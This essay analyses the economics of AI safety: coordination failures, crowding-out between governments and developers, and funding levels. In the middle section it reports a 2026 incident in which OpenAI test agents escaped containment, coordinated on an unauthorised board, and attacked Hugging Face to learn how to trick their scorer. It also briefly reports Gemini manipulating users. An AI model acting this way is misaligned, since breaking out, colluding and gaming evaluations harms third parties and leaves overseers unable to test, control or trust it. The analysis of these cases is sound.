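Bostrom and colleagues suggest that actors share their evidence and reasoning, demand a higher expected value before acting alone, or defer to the group. In their example of a higher threshold, four actors do best if each goes ahead only when its estimate is above 1 instead of 0. For the harmful project in the table, that would cut the chance of a mistake from 50% to 9%. With five actors, a majority vote would cut it from 58% to 3%.

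American microbiologists used the third remedy in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The suspension held until a conference in February 1975 produced guidelines. Deferring to national law can also work within a country, but it recreates the problem between countries because the most optimistic government is the most likely to permit the project.

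The curse also works in reverse when any one actor can block a joint decision. If a pacing agreement needs every frontier developer to sign, the developer that sees the least danger can block it.

The calculation probably overstates the effect among AI developers in one respect, because it assumes that their errors are independent. Developers read much of the same research and hire from one another, and if five developers all made the same error, they would be no more likely to go wrong than one. The least worried actor also needs chips to act on its optimism. But developers are not purely altruistic, and the prospect of profit may make all of them too optimistic.

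Bostrom and colleagues concede that people who defied their peers have often done good, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on that concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that past societies may have discouraged independent action too much, in which case the curse would have corrected an opposite bias. Their principle fits irreversible risks better than it fits leaks. Applied strictly, it might have kept the OpenAI employees from talking to a newspaper, although the leak helped outsiders judge the company's safety.

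### Knowing a rival's strength

Information about rivals can change how much risk actors take even if nobody's estimate of the danger changes. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that trade safety against performance while racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager compare races in which states' capabilities are unknown, privately known or public. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead brings a much larger chance of victory.

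Making capabilities public can reduce the danger or increase it. *Information in risky technology races*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, explains that states compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, and that public information keeps a state from cutting corners because it wrongly believes it is behind. But states that learn they are nearly level have more reason to take risks. This effect should be worst when a small lead is likely to decide the race, which may help explain why public information was harmful in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where even the smallest lead wins outright.

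An inspection scheme might be safer if it revealed whether a developer was following the rules but not how advanced its best model was. That would be hard for a rule about capabilities, since inspectors could hardly report a breach without giving away something about the model.

### Groups facing a shared loss

Experimenters can separate disbelief in a risk from free-riding by telling every player how large the risk is. Manfred Milinski and co-authors did this in a 2008 experiment, which *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes and partly repeats. Each player in a group of six received €40 and put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it didn't, they lost their remaining money with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the group.

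A player who pays an equal share of €20 keeps €20 if the group succeeds. If nobody pays anything, each player keeps an average of €36 at the 10% risk, €20 at 50% and €4 at 90%. At 10%, players who care only about money do better as a group if nobody pays, so refusing to pay isn't free-riding. At 90%, they lose heavily by failing to cooperate.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that groups contributed more when the risk of loss was high. Even when the risk was 90%, only about half the groups reached the target. Across the three risk levels, most groups fell just short, so they contributed nearly the full amount and still faced the loss. Agreement that the danger was large helped, but it did not ensure that groups reached the target.

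*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that communication helped cooperative players persevere after their group had fallen behind, but did not change the behaviour of committed free-riders. The study suggests that climate negotiators may achieve more by drawing on existing goodwill than by persuading sceptics. However, the free-riders in the game were unwilling to contribute, which is different from doubting the danger.

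Cooperation is harder still when nobody knows how much effort is needed to prevent a catastrophe. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied this by hiding the exact threshold for catastrophe from the players in their experiments. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which reviews such experiments, reports that groups coordinate well when they know the threshold, but that coordination collapses and catastrophe is "all but guaranteed" when the threshold is uncertain.

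A variation on Milinski's game helps explain the difference. Suppose a group at the 90% risk level has collected €118 and knows it needs €120. A player with €20 left would keep €18 by paying the last €2, but only €2 on average by doing nothing, so paying is easily worthwhile.

Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from €100 to €140, the group has collected €120 and each player has €20 left. Another €2 raises the chance of safety from 50% to 55%. The expected payoff of the player who pays it falls from €11.00 to €10.71, while that of each of the other five rises by €0.90. No selfish player will pay, even though the group would gain €4.21 overall.

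AI developers face an uncertain threshold, because nobody knows exactly which capabilities would make a catastrophe likely. Unlike the players in these experiments, they also disagree about the odds of one. A vague warning may still be useful, since the same review reports that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

### Who expected what in 2026

People inside and outside the AI companies have very different expectations of AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic staff in August, asking both groups mostly the same questions.

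| Expectation for 2030 | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 91% | 39% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their own current work | Over half | 5% of workers |
| Average share of their working time that AI could cover | 75% | 28% of workers |
| Median US growth rate implied by their answers | 17.1% | 5.4% |

In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The groups therefore seem to disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do, and less about what would follow. These questions concern capabilities and the economy, so they bear only indirectly on the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's staff are also an unusual group, since people who expect little from AI have less reason to work there.

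But experts in general also expect AI to spread much faster than the public does. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, experts expect generative AI to help with 80% of American working hours by 2030, while the public expects 10%. Two people who expect advanced AI at different times can agree about how dangerous it would be and still disagree about paying for safety now. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a loss 24 years away counts for about half as much as the same loss today.

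The public is worried about AI, but often about other things. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults and found that 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while only 9% were more excited than concerned. In a larger survey in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that the most common fear among Americans, shared by 64%, was that AI would cost people their jobs, while 56% feared that people would come to depend on it for their thinking. Stanford HAI reports that 73% of experts expect AI to have a positive effect on jobs, compared with 23% of the public.

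According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), many people who build AI fear that it could destroy humanity, while most people see it as a slightly better search engine. A government that responds to public concern may therefore focus on employment and leave preventing catastrophe to others.

Officials' views are harder to determine. President Trump has spoken of AI mainly as a race to win, whereas the Democratic congressman Greg Casar, in remarks that The National (2026) reported in July, called for mandatory independent testing and international cooperation against "absolute disaster". The dialogue that the American and Chinese governments agreed to in September suggests that both see some danger. But talking commits them to little, so it doesn't show how much either government would give up to reduce the risk.

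### Whether shared evidence narrows the gap

Casar was reacting to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents whose hacking ability OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI didn't find out for about a week, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI then asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what the agents had done between 7 and 13 July.

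Earlier accounts of the attack on Hugging Face described one or two agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The investigation by METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They did so mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

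The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that this was "exactly what has been predicted" by people who worry about losing control of AI. He was struck that separate agents had set aside their own tasks to help one another.

Sceptics blamed the company. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practices would have prevented the incident. She thinks talk of rogue models conveniently excuses OpenAI while making its products look powerful. Newport points out in *Did OpenAI's new model go rogue* that the systems were built to get around restrictions and break into servers. Klonick (2026) warns in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that such hype leads regulators to the wrong fixes.

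The dispute continued after METR published its findings. Days later, in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, Marcus (2026) endorsed the neuroscientist Anil Seth's criticism of a popular retelling that described the agents as secret civilisations. In October, Higgins (2026) still argued in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that OpenAI had failed to restrict agents that were following a logical path.

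People disagree partly about how surprising the incident was. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, argues that expert assessments and hacking tests had already implied that leading models could carry out such an attack. Someone who knew this should not have changed their mind much about what the models could do. The cooperation among hundreds of agents is a better reason to reconsider, because a test of one model's hacking skill would not reveal it.

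People who interpret an incident the same way can still disagree widely about the risk. Suppose one observer puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and another at 0.1%, and both think such an incident is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it would be otherwise. By Bayes' rule, each should triple the odds. The first estimate rises to 25% and the second to about 0.3%, so the gap grows from about 10 percentage points to about 25. It would take four independent incidents of this strength to raise the second estimate from 0.1% to above the 6% at which the safety measure in the first example becomes worthwhile. An observer who thinks careless testing would produce such incidents just as often whether or not a catastrophe is coming has no reason to change their estimate.

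Rational people can disagree about the size of the risk because they start from different assumptions about AI. A theorem by Robert Aumann, which Bostrom and colleagues cite, rules out disagreement only among rational people who start from the same assumptions and whose estimates are common knowledge. People also may not trust the same investigators. OpenAI chose which week METR and Redwood could examine, and its own report left out the instructions it had given the agents. A government or rival that suspected OpenAI of hiding its mistakes or advertising its models would have reason to discount both OpenAI's report and the one by METR and Redwood.

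The two camps disagree less about what to do. Seth, who rejects the talk of civilisations, still thinks the incident shows a need to "massively improve" how companies test and contain their models. OpenAI says it has strengthened its monitoring and better isolated its tests. Measures like these can be worthwhile at almost any estimate of the risk of catastrophe. If better monitoring costs a developer 3 and saves it 4 in ordinary break-ins, lawsuits and lost customers, the developer that puts the risk at 0.1% will pay for it too. Slowing down brings few such savings, so that developer would have to see the danger as greater before it slowed down voluntarily.

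## Governments and developers each leaving safety to the other

AI companies often ask governments to take charge of safety, and officials often answer that safety is the companies' job. Even if both recognize the danger, each has some reason to hold back and hope the other will do the work.

### Two payers and one good

Suppose a government and a developer each have 100 to divide between safety and everything else, and both benefit from all the safety that either buys. Each values the two equally in logarithms, so it maximises

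ln(100 − g) + ln(g + h),

where g is its own contribution and h is the other's. These are the same preferences as in the example of group size, where well-being was private spending multiplied by the public good. Another unit of safety is worth 1/(g + h) and costs 1/(100 − g) in lost private spending. Setting these equal gives

g = (100 − h)/2.

Each therefore subtracts the other's contribution from 100 and gives half of what remains. If both do this, each gives 33, though both would be better off if each gave 50.

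| | Government gives | Developer gives | Total safety | Government's well-being | Developer's well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts separately | 33 | 33 | 67 | 4,444 | 4,444 |
| Best for the two together | 50 | 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Government gives 10 more | 43 | 28 | 72 | 4,061 | 5,136 |
| Government commits to giving nothing | 0 | 50 | 50 | 5,000 | 2,500 |

When the government spends 10 more on safety, the developer spends 5 less, so total safety spending rises by only 5. Economists call this crowding out.

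The last row shows that each side has a reason to announce that safety is the other's responsibility. If a government convinces the developer that it will never contribute, the government does as well as it would under the best joint arrangement, and the developer bears the whole loss. But the developer can try the same thing, and if neither gives in, neither contributes anything to safety.

### When crowding-out is complete

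The developer offset only half of the government's extra 10 because the government took the money from its own private spending. If the government instead taxes the developer 10 and spends it on safety, the developer can cut its own contribution from 33 to 23. Total safety and the amount the developer keeps for itself then both stay at 67.

Peter Warr proved this result in 1983, and Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian generalised it in 1986. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, explain that the result doesn't depend on a particular form of preferences, such as the logarithmic form used here. It holds only if the money moves only between actors who already contribute and all of them still contribute afterwards.

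Crowding-out is incomplete when either condition fails. If the government taxed the developer 50, the developer would stop contributing but couldn't cut its contribution below zero. The government would give 75, and total safety would rise from 67 to 75. If the government instead took 10 from a third party that contributed nothing, it would give 40, the developer would give 30, and the total would reach 70. A tax on a developer that neglects safety can therefore raise total safety more than the same tax on a careful one.

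Subsidies can fail in the same way. The lecture notes *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017) consider a government that subsidises private contributions to a public good from its own budget for that good. With a 50% subsidy, a developer that contributes 10 to safety pays only 5, but the government then has 5 less to spend on safety itself. Total safety spending therefore rises by only the 5 the developer paid, as it would have without the subsidy.

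A subsidy works if it comes out of private spending. According to Faias and colleagues, Varian showed in 1994 that two contributors can both gain by subsidising each other. If the government and the developer each agreed to pay half of the other's contribution, each would pay only half the cost of an extra unit, and the total would rise to the optimal 100.

The neutrality result also assumes that contributors ignore their own effect on prices, according to *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good*. That assumption is doubtful for the largest AI developers and governments, since a big new safety programme could raise the wages of the few people qualified to work on it.

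### Crowding-out in the laboratory

Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, measured the effect with 108 economics students in groups of three. Each student had seven tokens per round and chose how many to put into a group investment. If all three acted selfishly, each would put in three and earn 61 cents. If all three put in six, each would earn 109 cents. But a student who put in nothing while the other two put in six each would earn 210 cents.

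For some students, a "tax" instead put two tokens into the group investment automatically. A selfish student would still be expected to contribute three tokens in total, and so to add only one voluntarily. The students played 20 rounds and changed partners every four rounds.

The average contribution, including the two-token tax, rose by 0.57 tokens, whereas complete crowding-out would have left it unchanged. The students had therefore cut their voluntary contributions by 1.43 tokens, or 71.5% of the tax. In the last round with each set of partners, when giving more could no longer encourage the others to give, crowding-out averaged 84%. Andreoni took the incomplete crowding-out as evidence that people get some private satisfaction from contributing.

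Later experiments found more crowding-out. Sutter and Weck-Hannemann (2004), in *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis*, repeated Andreoni's conditions and found that crowding-out was almost complete. The experiment in *Crowding Out Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods* used two tax levels and new partners every round. Its results rejected complete crowding-out in only one of three comparisons, the one closest to Andreoni's design.

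Andreoni cites much lower estimates from outside the laboratory, which suggest that government grants displaced 5% to 28% of private donations to charities and public radio. Donors may not notice a grant, whereas the students could see exactly how the tax changed their payoffs. A frontier developer is more like the students, because it knows which tests a government institute is running on its models.

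Companies also have private reasons to contribute to safety, which should reduce crowding-out. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that many people joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks recruits to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice afterward. A developer that funds safety work to attract staff has reason to continue even if a government funds similar work.

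### When public work makes private work more valuable

Crowding-out happens because the government's contribution can replace the developer's, but some safety work needs both. For example, testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may require a government to supply classified knowledge and the developer to supply access to the model and staff who understand it.

Suppose the government and the developer have the same preferences as before, but the level of safety is now the smaller of their contributions, as in a weakest-link good. Each then matches whatever the other gives, up to 50. If both start at 33 and the government gives 10 more, the developer also gives 10 more. If the government instead cuts its testing by 10, the developer also cuts its effort by 10.

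Public standards can also help developers profit from being careful. Suppose a safety test costs a developer 8 and would bring in 20 if every customer believed the result. If only a quarter of customers trust the developer's own claims about its product, the test brings in 5 and the developer skips it. If a public testing standard raises that share to 60%, the test brings in 12 and the developer pays for it.

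Google also acted on an outside test. According to Founders Pledge, which directs money to charities, the research nonprofit FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused direct requests to do so. After FAR.AI disclosed the problem, Google, which had a commercial reason to fix it, built its own manipulation tests and reduced Gemini's compliance on those topics by over 50 percentage points.

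Whether governments should worry about crowding out developers' own safety spending depends on what the governments fund. A grant for alignment research that a developer would have funded anyway may add little. Independent checks are harder for a developer to replace, because much of their value comes from someone else doing them.

### Sacks's challenge to the companies

Anthropic has asked for increasingly strict regulation while continuing to build stronger models. It supported transparency laws in California and New York in 2025. In 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that transparency was no longer enough and proposed rules modelled on those for aviation. Under these rules, outside experts would test every model above a threshold of computing power, and the government could block any that posed unacceptable risks.

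Sacks, by then an adviser to Trump, mocked the plan as a "DMV for AI", comparing it to the offices that license American drivers (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). He also opposed letting the industry set up its own regulator, warning that a voluntary body could become mandatory and put open models at a disadvantage (Benzinga, 2026, *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'*).

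When Amodei called for pacing in September, Sacks replied that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier and could simply agree not to build superintelligence. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks objected to two of the companies' requests. He said they didn't need an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel", and he opposed an approval process that would replace product liability.

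Two days later, Sacks told Bloomberg that making a safe product was a company's basic duty and that the companies seemed to be bargaining over that duty, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026). He was open to standards for transparency and audits, as long as the auditors were not too close to AI companies. On the same day, Trump dismissed fears of AI escaping human control.

Sacks is right that companies can do a lot on their own. Altman said OpenAI now writes a "safety case", a structured argument that an activity is safe enough, before any training run it expects to increase capability significantly. He added that earlier policies had focused on releasing finished models and neglected what happens during development (Constantin 2026, *Sam Altman*). Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and has taken first steps towards following the legislation he proposes.

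At first, neither company slowed down much. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted on 16 September that nobody had named a model that would be delayed as a result. Six days later, METR published a summary of its pre-release tests of another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic did not pause releases until the end of November.

But asking for regulation is different from asking the government to pay. A company that calls for mandatory testing would bear the burden along with its rivals. In the two-payer example, the developer could protect everyone by contributing 50 alone, but a real developer that slows down alone may fall behind a less careful rival, and only a rule or an agreement can prevent that.

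The officials may not be free-riding either. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), Sacks said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic". If he believes that, an offer to share the burden of safety won't persuade him to act.

### Who pays for testing and research

Budgets give a clearer picture than public statements. Governments, companies and charities all pay for work on AI safety, in roughly these amounts:

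| Recipient | Main payers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Security Institute | British government | £66 million in 2025–26, then a planned £60 million a year to 2029–30 |
| America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation | US government | About $15 million in 2026 |
| Alignment Project | Governments, companies and charities | £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI |
| AI Safety Fund | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and charitable donors | Just over $10 million at its launch in 2023 |
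| METR | Mostly charitable donors | About $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder | $22.7 million in October 2026 |

The UK AI Security Institute's figures come from the spending plans of the science department (DSIT) and exclude the £120 million the Treasury announced in October 2026. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, which gives researchers up to £1 million each. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The institute lists Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, and Canadian and Australian public bodies among the other funders.

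OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* puts the company's contribution at $7.5 million and says that no single organisation can make AGI safe. The grant equals 0.025% of the $30 billion OpenAI was seeking from investors in September. However, it is a poor measure of OpenAI's total safety effort, because developers probably spend far more on internal safety work.

Charitable donors now pay for much of the independent evaluation. METR's *Updates* reports commitments for a six-month period that total nearly five times the American center's annual budget, though donors may pay them over several years. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists a single grant that also exceeds that budget, but only part of that money belongs in the comparison because Epoch AI does much broader research than safety testing.

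Founders Pledge says that nonprofits are helping the European Union's AI Office, which has a mandate to enforce safety standards but lacks the capacity. It describes grants of $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research for evaluations of manipulation by AI. This help makes enforcement possible sooner, but it may also weaken the case for giving the office a larger budget and so crowd out government safety efforts, much as those efforts can crowd out developers' own.

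Evaluators face a further problem because their work is most useful when it is unwelcome to the companies they examine. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. METR's founder had said earlier, in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, that it was open to donations from such employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

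METR still relies on the companies for access to their models and for a large amount of free use. Sacks has questioned its independence. A company that disliked METR's findings could make its work much harder by withdrawing these, even if it had never given METR money. A law that guaranteed evaluators access would remove that threat.

### Fees from drug makers and nuclear operators

In other industries, the law determines who pays for safety checks. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug makers for reviewing their products. A new drug application that requires clinical data costs the company more than $4 million, whether or not the FDA approves the drug. Industry fees cover about two thirds of the agency's work on human drugs.

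The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly its whole budget from the companies it regulates, apart from some activities that Congress excludes. Companies pay around $5 million a year for each operating power reactor, and the commission bills separately by the hour for reviews and inspections.

One worry is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The FDA's arrangement gives some grounds for concern because the agency negotiates both its fees and its review deadlines with the industry every five years. In 2008, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and co-authors found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. FDA staff disputed the analysis. Any such effect could come from the deadlines rather than the fees, although the industry got the deadlines in return for paying the fees.

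Nuclear operators have less leverage through their fees. Congress sets the commission's budget, the law sets the industry's share of it, and an operator can't withhold its fee or choose another regulator. Operators can still lobby Congress or offer jobs to the commission's staff, but they could do that even if taxpayers covered the whole budget.

The nuclear model therefore seems safer for AI than letting each developer hire its own evaluator. IFP estimates that the American center needs at least $84 million a year, and six large companies could cover that minimum by paying $14 million each. Congress could set the fee, and the center could assign an evaluator to each company.

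Fees would do little for safety if they replaced testing that developers already paid for. A minimum standard for each developer's own testing would stop careful developers from cutting back to offset the fee. Developers that had spent almost nothing on testing would have to both pay the fee and start testing, so most of the additional safety effort would come from them.

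## How far safety effort falls short of the social optimum

Measuring the shortfall requires knowing how much safety effort there is now, how much risk another unit of it would remove, and how much survival is worth. Outsiders can estimate current effort only roughly, and nobody knows how much risk more effort would remove. For the worth of survival, the official value of a statistical life is a usable estimate.

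### One nth of the optimum

A simple model gives a first guess without these numbers. Suppose n equal actors each value the total safety effort G at v × ln G, and each unit costs its supplier 1, as in the earlier example of large and small actors. Each actor values another unit at v/G, so actors deciding separately stop adding effort when G reaches v. Together they value another unit at nv/G, so the optimum is nv. They therefore supply 1/n of the optimum, which is half for two actors and a tenth for ten.

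The fraction changes if the benefits of effort fall off differently. Suppose that each unit removes the same fraction of whatever risk remains, and let b be what the first unit is worth to one actor, divided by its cost. The actors then supply ln(b)/ln(nb) of the optimum, or nothing if b is below 1. With ten actors, that gives:

| Worth of the first $1 of effort to one actor | Share of the optimum supplied |
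|---|---|
| $0.50 | 0% |
| $2 | 23% |
| $100 | 67% |

In the last row, the actors spend two thirds of the socially optimal amount on safety but leave ten times the optimal level of risk, because each counts only a tenth of the benefit of reducing risk. A small shortfall in spending can therefore leave much more risk than is optimal.

Real states and firms also differ in size, get private benefits from some safety work and fall behind rivals when they slow down. If Shulman and Thornley are right that the United States spends less on safety than its own citizens' interests justify, the shortfall is larger than any model of free-riding implies.

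### Counting money, people and computing power

Charitable funding is the easiest part of safety effort to count. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, whose figures add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The 2026 total relies on targets and guesses, including $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November. Both totals include some money twice because a few funders give to one another.

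More than half of the money comes from one funder. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Grantees may spend these commitments over several years. Manifund's figure for the same funder's 2025 giving is $409 million because it includes a fund for other catastrophic risks, so even the best-documented number depends on what counts as AI safety.

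Funding for AI safety has grown a great deal from a small base. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020.

The number of people working on AI safety has grown more slowly. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in 2025 and 500 on other AI safety work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The estimate is based on a list of known organisations and misses some that readers pointed out. Anthropic's staff survey in August 2026 had more respondents than the estimated 2025 total.

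Companies rarely publish how much they devote to safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is an exception, and it proposes that developers report how they divide their computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work used an estimated 6% of the company's research and development computing power during one week in the middle of the month. That figure excludes the computing power that serves customers. If research took half of the company's computing power, safety used 3% of the total, compared with the 5% that Gan assumes for a lab at full speed.

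The line between safety work and ordinary operations is also unclear. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) describes monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August. Such monitoring protects the company as well as the public. If OpenAI counted all of it as safety, it could report a much larger safety share than Anthropic without doing any more safety research.

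Spending on capabilities is far larger. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That is close to $40 billion a year, more than 20 times what all 13 charitable funders together expected to give. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) takes its figure from the company's filing to sell shares, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's commitments at roughly $800 billion. Some of this computing will serve customers instead of training new models, but customers' payments also fund the next model.

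Estimating a rough total requires some guesses. If half of Anthropic's $40 billion goes to research, 6% of that half is $1.2 billion a year. If OpenAI and Google each spend twice as much on safety computing, the three companies, the charities and the government institutes together spend about $8 billion. Salaries might bring the total to $10 billion, about 0.03% of American GDP.

### Jones's calculation

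*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the roughly 4% of GDP that the United States gave up during the COVID-19 pandemic. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. An earlier model by Jones and two co-authors implied that Americans would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic. The comparison with AI is also imperfect because people knew that staying at home would reduce infections, whereas nobody has an equally reliable way to reduce the risk from AI.

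Jones then treats society as one person who divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. The person should keep spending until the last dollar gives as much benefit through safety as it would through consumption. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, this condition becomes

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V.

Here δ is the risk of extinction, η is the percentage by which that risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and V is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. If a life is valued at $10 million and consumption is $56,000 a year, V is about 180. With a risk of 1% and an η of only 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so society should spend almost 1.8% of its income.

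Since η changes with spending, Jones assumes a curve on which each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before, and no amount of spending removes all of it. The simulations draw each value below at random from its range.

| Assumption | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction without spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Part of that share removed by spending one year's GDP | 50% | 0–99% |
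| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

In the baseline, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations, optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, because the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it. Valuing one future generation as large as the present one raises the average to 18.4%. Allowing risks of up to 10% raises it to 20.7%.

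### Working through the baseline by hand

The baseline takes only a few steps to reproduce. If a year's GDP removes half of the removable risk, the rate at which ten years of spending removes it is −10 × ln(0.5) = 6.93. A 40-year-old with 40 years to live will have 30 left when the danger arrives, which lowers V from 180 to 135, and discounting by 1% a year lowers it to 122. The best share then solves

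e^(6.93s) = 6.93 × 0.5 × 1% × 122 × (1 − s)² = 4.23 × (1 − s)².

The last factor is there because giving up consumption hurts more as people have less of it. At s = 15.8%, both sides equal about 3.0, which matches Jones's answer.

That answer is inconsistent with Jones's own value of life, however. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years' GDP, but the third of a percentage point of risk it removes is worth only about 0.4 years' GDP at that value. Even removing the entire 1% risk would be worth only 1.2 years' GDP.

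The equation seems to measure spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in single years of consumption, which makes survival look ten times as valuable as it should. Dividing V by ten turns the 4.23 into 0.423. The right-hand side is then smaller than the left even when s is zero, meaning the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is nothing.

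*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2002 result by Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb that, under broad assumptions, the best investment in information security never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. This limit also holds for the curve Jones uses. In the baseline, the removable half of the risk represents an expected loss of 0.61 years' GDP. The optimal spending to reduce it is therefore at most about 0.22 years' GDP, or 2.2% of GDP a year for ten years, however effective the spending is.

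Jones's conclusion still holds if the risk is larger. Once the units are consistent, the GDP shares of 8.3%, 15.8% and 23.2% that Jones gives for risks of 0.5%, 1% and 2% apply to risks of 5%, 10% and 20%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With the rest of the baseline unchanged, those estimates would still justify spending a large share of GDP on safety, but a 1% risk would not unless safety spending works better than the baseline assumes.

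### How much safety another dollar buys

Jones's baseline curve gives a pessimistic estimate of what the first dollars achieve. On this curve, spending $100 billion in the United States would lower the risk by about 1 in 90,000. Shulman and Thornley assume that their proposed measures would lower the risk of catastrophe by over 20 times as much as Jones's curve implies for the same spending. Both assumptions are judgements, and the difference between them is enough to determine whether a large programme is worthwhile.

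In slides from August 2025, Jones called it "straightforward" to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion. If a life is valued at $10 million, the benefit to Americans alone covers that cost if the spending lowers the risk by 1 in 34,000. A reduction of that size seems plausible if the best projects are much better than the average one. $100 billion is still about ten times the rough total of present spending.

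*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that a planner acting for society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even using the AI researcher Yann LeCun's low estimates of that risk. It calls the underinvestment in safety "colossal". But the calculation assumes that this spending would make AI completely safe, so the figure shows how much complete safety would be worth, not whether that much spending could achieve it.

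Extra funding may also be slow to improve safety. Coefficient Giving says that its main constraint is staff time, that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that organisations need time to hire and plan. It also encourages grantees to offer higher salaries to compete for talent, so some of the increase in spending goes to higher pay for the same work.

Smaller projects seem shorter of money. Manifund reports that grantmaking.ai received 581 applications for a $1 million round in 2026. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, but only 33 projects received grants. Large funders may lack people to run ambitious organisations while individual researchers lack small grants, in which case the return on additional funding depends on who receives it.

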